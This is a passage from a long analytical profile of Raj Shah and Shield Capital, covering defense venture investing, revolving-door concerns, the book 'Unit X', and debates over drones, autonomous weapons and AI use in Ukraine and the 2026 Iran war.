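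Shield also deserves little credit for HawkEye's start. The company opened in 2015, six years before Shield existed, and the contractor Raytheon invested in 2016. John Serafini, HawkEye's chief executive since that year, is also a partner at Shield, according to Altss' *Shield Capital*. HawkEye shows that a start-up can build a valuable business on government contracts. It offers less support for Shield's thesis that companies selling to both markets grow faster, because it sold mostly to one government.

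A single listing isn't much evidence about the whole fund either. Venture firms publicise their successes and rarely their failures, and private funds don't have to publish their returns.

Shield is a small investor in a market that has grown quickly. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) gives two totals for that year's venture investment in defense technology, $49.1 billion from PitchBook and $17.9 billion from CB Insights, which classifies companies differently. Shield's first fund, which it invests over several years, equals 0.4% of the larger total and 1% of the smaller. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and battlefield software, raised $2.5 billion in one round, more than 13 times the size of Shield's fund. Investment kept growing in 2026. *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (Tech Times, 2026), which uses a narrower count, puts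 it at $14.6 billion in the first five months, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025.

Despite investors' enthusiasm, the 15 most valuable defense start-ups together receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract money, according to a *Fortune* report cited in Wandzilak's *The Buyer Changed* (2026). Wandzilak, who works for a venture firm, sees this as room to grow, but it could also mean that investors have paid for sales that won't come.

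### The budget commission, NATO and the reserves

Shah told the National Security Innovation Network that many of the Pentagon's new innovation programs were "band aids to a broken core system". By then he was helping to examine that system as a member of the Commission on Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution Reform. Mike Rogers, then the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, had appointed him.

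The four words in the title describe the Pentagon's budget process, which dates from the 1960s. Officials plan a strategy, turn it into a five-year program, ask Congress for the first year's money and then spend it. This takes about two years, which is largely why program offices had no money ready for DIU's successful prototypes.

The commission's final report, in March 2024, recommended replacing the process with a new Defense Resourcing System. The commission proposed organising the budget around military capabilities, giving officials more freedom to move money during the year and letting them carry up to 5% of operating funds into the next. It also proposed letting officials pay for software from a single kind of funding. Congress normally provides separate money for developing, buying and maintaining equipment, but programmers do all three at once. Lawmakers would give up some power,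 though, because detailed budget lines are one of the main ways Congress controls the Pentagon.

The commission has finished its work, but Shah still appears to hold his other two posts. The NATO Innovation Fund listed him as a director in November 2026. The fund invests in young technology companies in Europe and began with about €1 billion from 24 NATO members, not including the United States. In July 2026 the Stimson Center still listed him as director of DIU's Joint Reserve Detachment, which he took over in October 2024. He leads nearly 50 part-time troops from across the services, many with technology careers, who advise military commands and support DIU's projects.

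### The revolving door

Shah helps lead a unit of the Pentagon's start-up office while running a firm that profits when start-ups sell to the Pentagon. William Hartung, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained US foreign policy, called Shah's move from DIU to venture capital "yet another variation on the revolving door" in *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*. He worries that people who stand to make money from moving quickly are shaping the debate about military AI, though he doesn't accuse Shah of breaking any rule.

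Shield's other hires give some support to the charge. Mike Brown, who ran DIU until 2022, is a partner. Lieutenant General Dan Caine joined as a venture partner in January 2025 and became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, that April. His predecessor as chairman, General CQ Brown, joined Shield's advisory board in February 2026.

The Defense Innovation Unit defends appointments like Shah's by saying it needs "dual fluency", an understanding of both military requirements and commercial technology. The argument is reasonable. DIUx's first director came from military research agencies and had trouble getting companies under contract. People who know start-ups well usually own parts of them, and few would sell everything for a part-time post. Bilden withdrew as Donald Trump's nominee for secretary of the Navy in 2017 because he would have had to sell family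 investments at a heavy loss.

Federal law deals with this mainly through recusal. Section 208 of the criminal code, which applies to reserve officers on duty, bars officials from taking part in a particular matter, such as a contract, that would affect their own finances or those of an organisation they help run. Unless he had a waiver, Shah could not work on a DIU award that would affect Shield's finances, such as one to a company it part-owns. General advice is harder to police, because a reservist who tells a commander that small satellites are worth buying may help his own investments without discussing any particular company.

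Another provision, section 207, permanently bars former officials from representing someone else before the government on a specific contract they personally worked on. It also bars them for two years from doing so on other contracts that were pending under their responsibility in their last year. For Shah's time running DIUx, the two-year ban would have ended in February 2020, after Arceo launched but before Shield opened.

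Little is publicly known about how Shah has applied these rules, either in his reserve post or in the early history of Resilience. DIU's announcement of the reserve post mentions his job at Shield but no recusal arrangement. He may well have one, since officers of his rank normally disclose their finances confidentially. While he ran DIUx, section 208 would not have stopped him from having a stake in a start-up such as Resilience, only from handling official matters that affected it. DIU could answer much of the criticism by publishing a list of the companies its reservists must stay away from.

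## The book "Unit X" and Shah's views on AI in war

Shah and Kirchhoff published *Unit X* with Scribner on 9 July 2024. The book is part memoir and part warning that the US military is losing its lead in technology and "might very well suffer an outright defeat" in a war with China. Bilal (2025), who reviewed it for Pakistan's *Journal of Aerospace & Security Studies*, notes that it mentions China 225 times in 336 pages. The *Financial Times* shortlisted the book for business book of the year.

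The first half tells the story of DIUx, including how Congress nearly closed it. Two days after Carter unveiled the new office, a friend on Capitol Hill phoned to say its entire budget was gone, according to PBS's *AI and Drone Warfare* (2024), an interview with both authors. Two staffers on the House Appropriations Committee were responsible. One said their boss was angry that none of the money was going to Indiana, according to a review of the book, Responsible Statecraft's *Big tech isn't gonna solve our problems*.

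The second half covers a national commission on AI, the threat from China, the war in Ukraine and the authors' later work in venture capital. Gerstell found it informative but less exciting than the first. In it, Shah also spends five pages proposing mandatory national service, a larger role for the National Guard and for ROTC (which trains officers at universities), and immigration reform. Gerstell thought these were good ideas but "hardly novel".

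They do fit the rest of the book. Shah counts the free movement of talent among America's main advantages, and the Ukraine chapter describes what an army can do when it calls up thousands of programmers. But these proposals would bring people into the military without changing how it buys equipment.

Gerstell's main complaint is about that gap. Shah and Kirchhoff know Pentagon purchasing very well, but on wider reform they offer little beyond shorter buying cycles and more of a Silicon Valley mentality. DIUx's methods don't fill the gap, because they relied on exceptions. Kirchhoff said in ChinaTalk's *The Pentagon's Innovation Insurgents* that the office's most important early tool was its power to seek waivers from Pentagon rules. The official in charge of a rule had 14 days to answer a request, and a refusal went straight to Carter. That can work for one small office, but a defense secretary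 couldn't settle such disputes for the whole Pentagon. Shah had already backed more detailed reforms as a member of the budget commission that reported four months before the book came out.

### Shah's case

Shah argued for more AI and drones in several 2024 interviews, usually alongside Kirchhoff. Put together, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Commercial companies now lead the military in AI, drones and other fast-changing technology.
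2. America's rivals are adopting the same technology.
3. Cheap autonomous systems can destroy expensive crewed ones.
4. The Pentagon still spends nearly all its weapons money on older kinds of equipment.
5. It should therefore move money to the new systems and buy fewer of the old ones.

Kirchhoff told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had each become worth more than the whole US defense industry. Shah compared the United States with its rivals using the innovator's dilemma, a business theory about why successful companies are slow to adopt products that threaten their existing ones. The United States has a large stock of weapons that have served it well, while its rivals have less to protect.

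As an example of the threat to crewed weapons, Shah told PBS about the 31 Abrams tanks that the United States sent to Ukraine. The Abrams is among the most advanced tanks in the world, but cheap drones had disabled a quarter of them, about eight tanks, and Ukraine withdrew the rest from the front.

Kirchhoff said that Replicator, a Pentagon program to field large numbers of autonomous systems, took about 0.7% of the weapons budget. Shah repeated the figure and asked whether the right share was 1% or 5%. Five percent of the $280 billion weapons budget that Kirchhoff cited would be $14 billion a year, roughly the price of a new aircraft carrier. The 0.7% figure may be too high, since it would come to about $2 billion a year and the Pentagon had planned to spend about $1 billion on Replicator over two years.

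Shah said everyone favours innovation until they have to choose whether to spend less on troops, fighter jets or aircraft carriers. He didn't say which he would cut, and said the next president and defense secretary would face the problem. Kirchhoff suggested giving up some future carriers because he thought hypersonic missiles had made carriers too vulnerable.

When the host suggested that drones might replace costly fighters like the F-16, which Shah had flown, he said he "wholeheartedly" agreed, but added that crewed aircraft would still have a role and that the change would take time. He expected it to be a cultural shock for an air force run by pilots. He recalled Billy Mitchell, the general whom the Army court-martialled in 1925 after he attacked his superiors for neglecting air power.

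Shah and Kirchhoff (2024) made the argument in the *New York Times* that September in *The U.S. Military Is Not Ready for the New Era of Warfare*. The essay opens with the First Matabele War of 1893, in which about 700 men fighting for the British South Africa Company used Maxim machine guns against a far larger African army. The comparison shows how much a new weapon can matter, but only one side had machine guns in 1893. Drones are cheap enough for both sides to buy, so the closer parallel may be the First World War, in which machine guns on both sides helped produce a stalemate.

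Shah was nevertheless optimistic about AI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that "all the tier ones" among large language models were American, though he wasn't sure the lead would last. In late 2026 the strongest models were still American, and the best openly available Chinese models were some months behind. Scharre (2026), who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects the United States to have no advantage in AI or drones like the one it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

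Shah had little sympathy for the Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google withdrew from the project. Shah, who had attended some Maven meetings, called the protesters a "vocal minority" and said the engineers working on it, many of them Indian and Chinese immigrants, loved it. But people who work on a project are likely to approve of it, and the protesters' objection to helping the military choose targets doesn't depend on how many people shared it. The book is harsher, calling engineers like the protesters "hopelessly naïve" according to Bilal, who thinks it avoids the real debate about autonomous weapons.

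In 2026 Shah applied part of the argument to Europe's rearmament when he made the case for investing in UFORCE.

### The evidence from Ukraine

Shah and Kirchhoff visited Ukraine in October 2023, and the war there is their main evidence. *Ukraine and the Battlefield of the Future*, a chapter adapted from the book, compares the price of attack and defence. Russia hit Ukrainian power stations with Iranian drones that cost about $20,000 each, and Ukraine shot them down with Western missiles that cost $140,000 to $500,000, or 7 to 25 times as much. A missile may still be worth firing to save a power station, but a country can't keep spending at that ratio for long.

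But such an advantage may be temporary. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, argues that new weapons can seem revolutionary until militaries develop countermeasures. Russia placed powerful jammers every six miles along the front, and some Ukrainian drones lost contact after a few hundred yards. A British think tank put Ukraine's losses at 5,000 drones a month. But if they had all been the $400 exploding drones that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, saw in Ukraine, the monthly loss would have been $2 million, the price of four of the more expensive missiles. Losses on that scale are affordable, which supports Shah's view that the military needs "more mass", or greater numbers.

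Drones also made older weapons more effective. Ukrainian gunners often needed 60 rounds to hit a target without a spotter, but five or fewer when a small commercial drone showed them where their shells landed. This supports Shah's call for more drones more strongly than his call for fewer older weapons, because a spotting drone is useless without a gun and shells.

Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, drew the opposite lesson from the war. He said in 2022 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much in Ukraine" and that what mattered was mass production of serious weapons. He added that anyone praising a DIU project should have to say when it would go into production, how many units would be made, what each would cost and how it would work against China.

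Kirchhoff and Shah accept that LaPlante was "not altogether wrong" and that start-ups were modest players compared with the prime contractors. They have also acknowledged that none of Ukraine's start-ups could produce enough to change the course of the war. Sam Winter-Levy reached a similar verdict in *Foreign Policy*, judging that commercial technology had not yet revolutionised warfare. He called the book "readable and insightful" but "at times hyperbolic".

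Their best defence is that the Pentagon had hardly tried. Its fastest way to arm Ukraine was to ship equipment it already owned, and it had bought very little from the start-ups DIU had worked with. It also treated commercial satellite images as secret once they reached military networks, so staff couldn't automatically share them with Ukraine, even when the same pictures were already on CNN. These failures explain why the technology reached the front slowly, but not how much difference it would have made in larger quantities.

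LaPlante's question about China is harder to answer. "Unit X" compares the B-21 bomber, at a reported $692 million each, with Anduril's ALTIUS, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, at about $250,000. The price of one bomber would buy nearly 2,800 of the drones. But a bomber can cross an ocean, attack, and return to fly again, and the book acknowledges that some missions need one.

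Distance matters even more around Taiwan. The large American garrison on Okinawa is about 400 miles from Taipei, so the chapter is wrong to put the nearest permanent US forces 7,000 miles away. Even 400 miles is far beyond the range of the small quadcopters that worked so well in Ukraine, so fighting in the Pacific would require larger and more expensive drones.

### Hartung's objections

Hartung, the Quincy Institute researcher who criticised Shah's move into venture capital, was replying to the *Times* essay. He agrees that the Pentagon's purchasing is badly out of date and that many of its weapons don't suit likely wars, but he opposes rushing into autonomous weapons.

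Hartung first objects to the essay's talk of a "civilizational race" with China. He argues that attempts to restrict the weapons will fail once winning becomes the main aim, and the essay never raises the possibility of negotiating limits. Shah's best answer is his remark to PBS that adversaries "have a vote". American restraint won't stop an enemy from using weapons that choose their own targets. This is a good reason to prepare for such weapons, but also to negotiate, because an agreement might restrain the enemy too. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre gives Hartung some support, arguing that competition pushes militaries to take humans out of decisions even though they don't necessarily want to.

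Hartung also expects more civilian deaths. American drone strikes killed many civilians despite claims about their accuracy, and he fears that a malfunctioning robotic weapon could cause mass slaughter. PBS host Walter Isaacson asked about a weapon ten times as accurate as a human. Almost certainly it was Shah who replied that greater accuracy and less collateral damage would be "all good things", as long as humans ultimately made the decision. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but Isaacson turned to Kirchhoff next.

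Shah's answer is fair for a single strike, but he didn't address Hartung's further argument that governments will go to war more readily when fewer of their own troops are at risk. A weapon that kills a tenth as many civilians per strike will kill just as many in total if commanders order ten times as many strikes.

Finally, he objects that the Pentagon has a long record of "miracle weapons" that cost too much and achieved too little. He cites the sensors meant to cut supply lines in Vietnam, Ronald Reagan's missile shield and the F-35 fighter, whose backers promised it would be cheaper and now expect it to cost $2 trillion over its lifetime. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* makes the same argument about Replicator. Responsible Statecraft, the institute's magazine, adds that better technology could not have changed the outcome of the wars in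 Iraq and Afghanistan, because their missions were unwinnable.

The best reply in *Unit X* is DIUx's buying method. Someone buying a commercial drone can test it and see the price first, whereas the F-35's buyers committed to an aircraft that didn't exist yet. This method works well for quadcopters and satellite images, but less well for autonomous weapons, which have no civilian customers and need complex software of the kind that delayed the F-35. It also can't help a government decide whether a war is worth fighting.

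Like Hartung, Laleh Khalili suspects a profit motive. In *Collective Property Private Control*, published in the London Review of Books, she argues that Silicon Valley simply wants a share of the Pentagon's spending. Demand has grown since Shah made his case. In *'If you don't act now, it will be existential'*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the wars in Ukraine and Iran have helped turn defense technology from a taboo investment into a favourite of venture capitalists. Shah's stake in that market is a reason to want evidence from people without one, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

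### Keeping a human in the loop

Shah told PBS that the Pentagon had been "pretty clear" that life-or-death decisions always have a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves each attack. The Pentagon directive then in force, 3000.09, was looser. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allowed the military to develop weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, subject to review by senior officials.

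Shah wants many more autonomous systems but also wants humans to make the final decision, which jamming makes difficult. A person can approve a drone's attack only while in contact with it. Ukrainian start-ups have already built drones that can navigate without GPS, and an army that keeps losing its radio links has a strong reason to let drones choose their targets too. Shah did not explain in either his PBS or his Council on Foreign Relations interview what a drone should do when it loses contact.

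The podcast's host asked Kirchhoff whether the military might end up with a way of fighting that it couldn't control very well. Kirchhoff told the Council on Foreign Relations that whether the United States could use these systems safely was "very much an open question". He said people will have to plan the weapons' behaviour in advance for situations where communications fail. He also warned about accidental wars and mentioned the Gulf of Tonkin, where in 1964 American ships reported an attack that probably never happened and Congress authorised force in Vietnam. The host didn't ask Shah, so we can't tell from the exchange whether he agrees.

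In the two interviews, Shah discussed control mainly as a matter of who decides to fire, and he didn't discuss AI systems that might act against their operators' intentions. Bilal thinks the book does little to fill this gap and focuses far more on getting new technology to the military than on controlling it. The chapter on Ukraine includes the joke that "the killer robots crowd finally had something to worry about".

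Kirchhoff, who once worked at the AI company Anthropic, has discussed in more detail how the government should deal with AI developers. In the ChinaTalk interview, he asked whether the government could rely on private companies for AI as NASA relies on SpaceX for launches, with little oversight of the engineering. A fault in an AI system, unlike a failed launch, can go unnoticed for a long time, which weakens the comparison.

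### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that the campaign made AI central to American warfighting. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's employees had protested. In November, *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

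This is strong evidence for Shah's claim that commercial companies now lead in military AI. The war also gives some support to his warning about expensive weapons. Scharre writes that cheap drones and AI are helping weaker states challenge the United States. He contrasts the 50,000 drones the US Army is buying with Ukraine's four million a year. Iran also destroyed costly American aircraft, though with missiles. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a former venture partner at Shah's firm, said the price of lethality was on "an exponential decrease" (Vincent, 2026, *Gen. Caine urges industry to lean more into 'shared risk'*).

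The evidence against Shah's case comes from Minab, where a strike killed about 120 children at a school. *Newsweek* cited press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision.

If the officials are right, neither of the safeguards Shah relies on was enough. A more accurate weapon doesn't help when the target is a mistake, and a person who approves a strike using old information can make the same error as the machine. The pace probably increased the risk of mistakes, since 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people would have shared the work. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it isn't yet clear how much AI contributed to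 the deaths.
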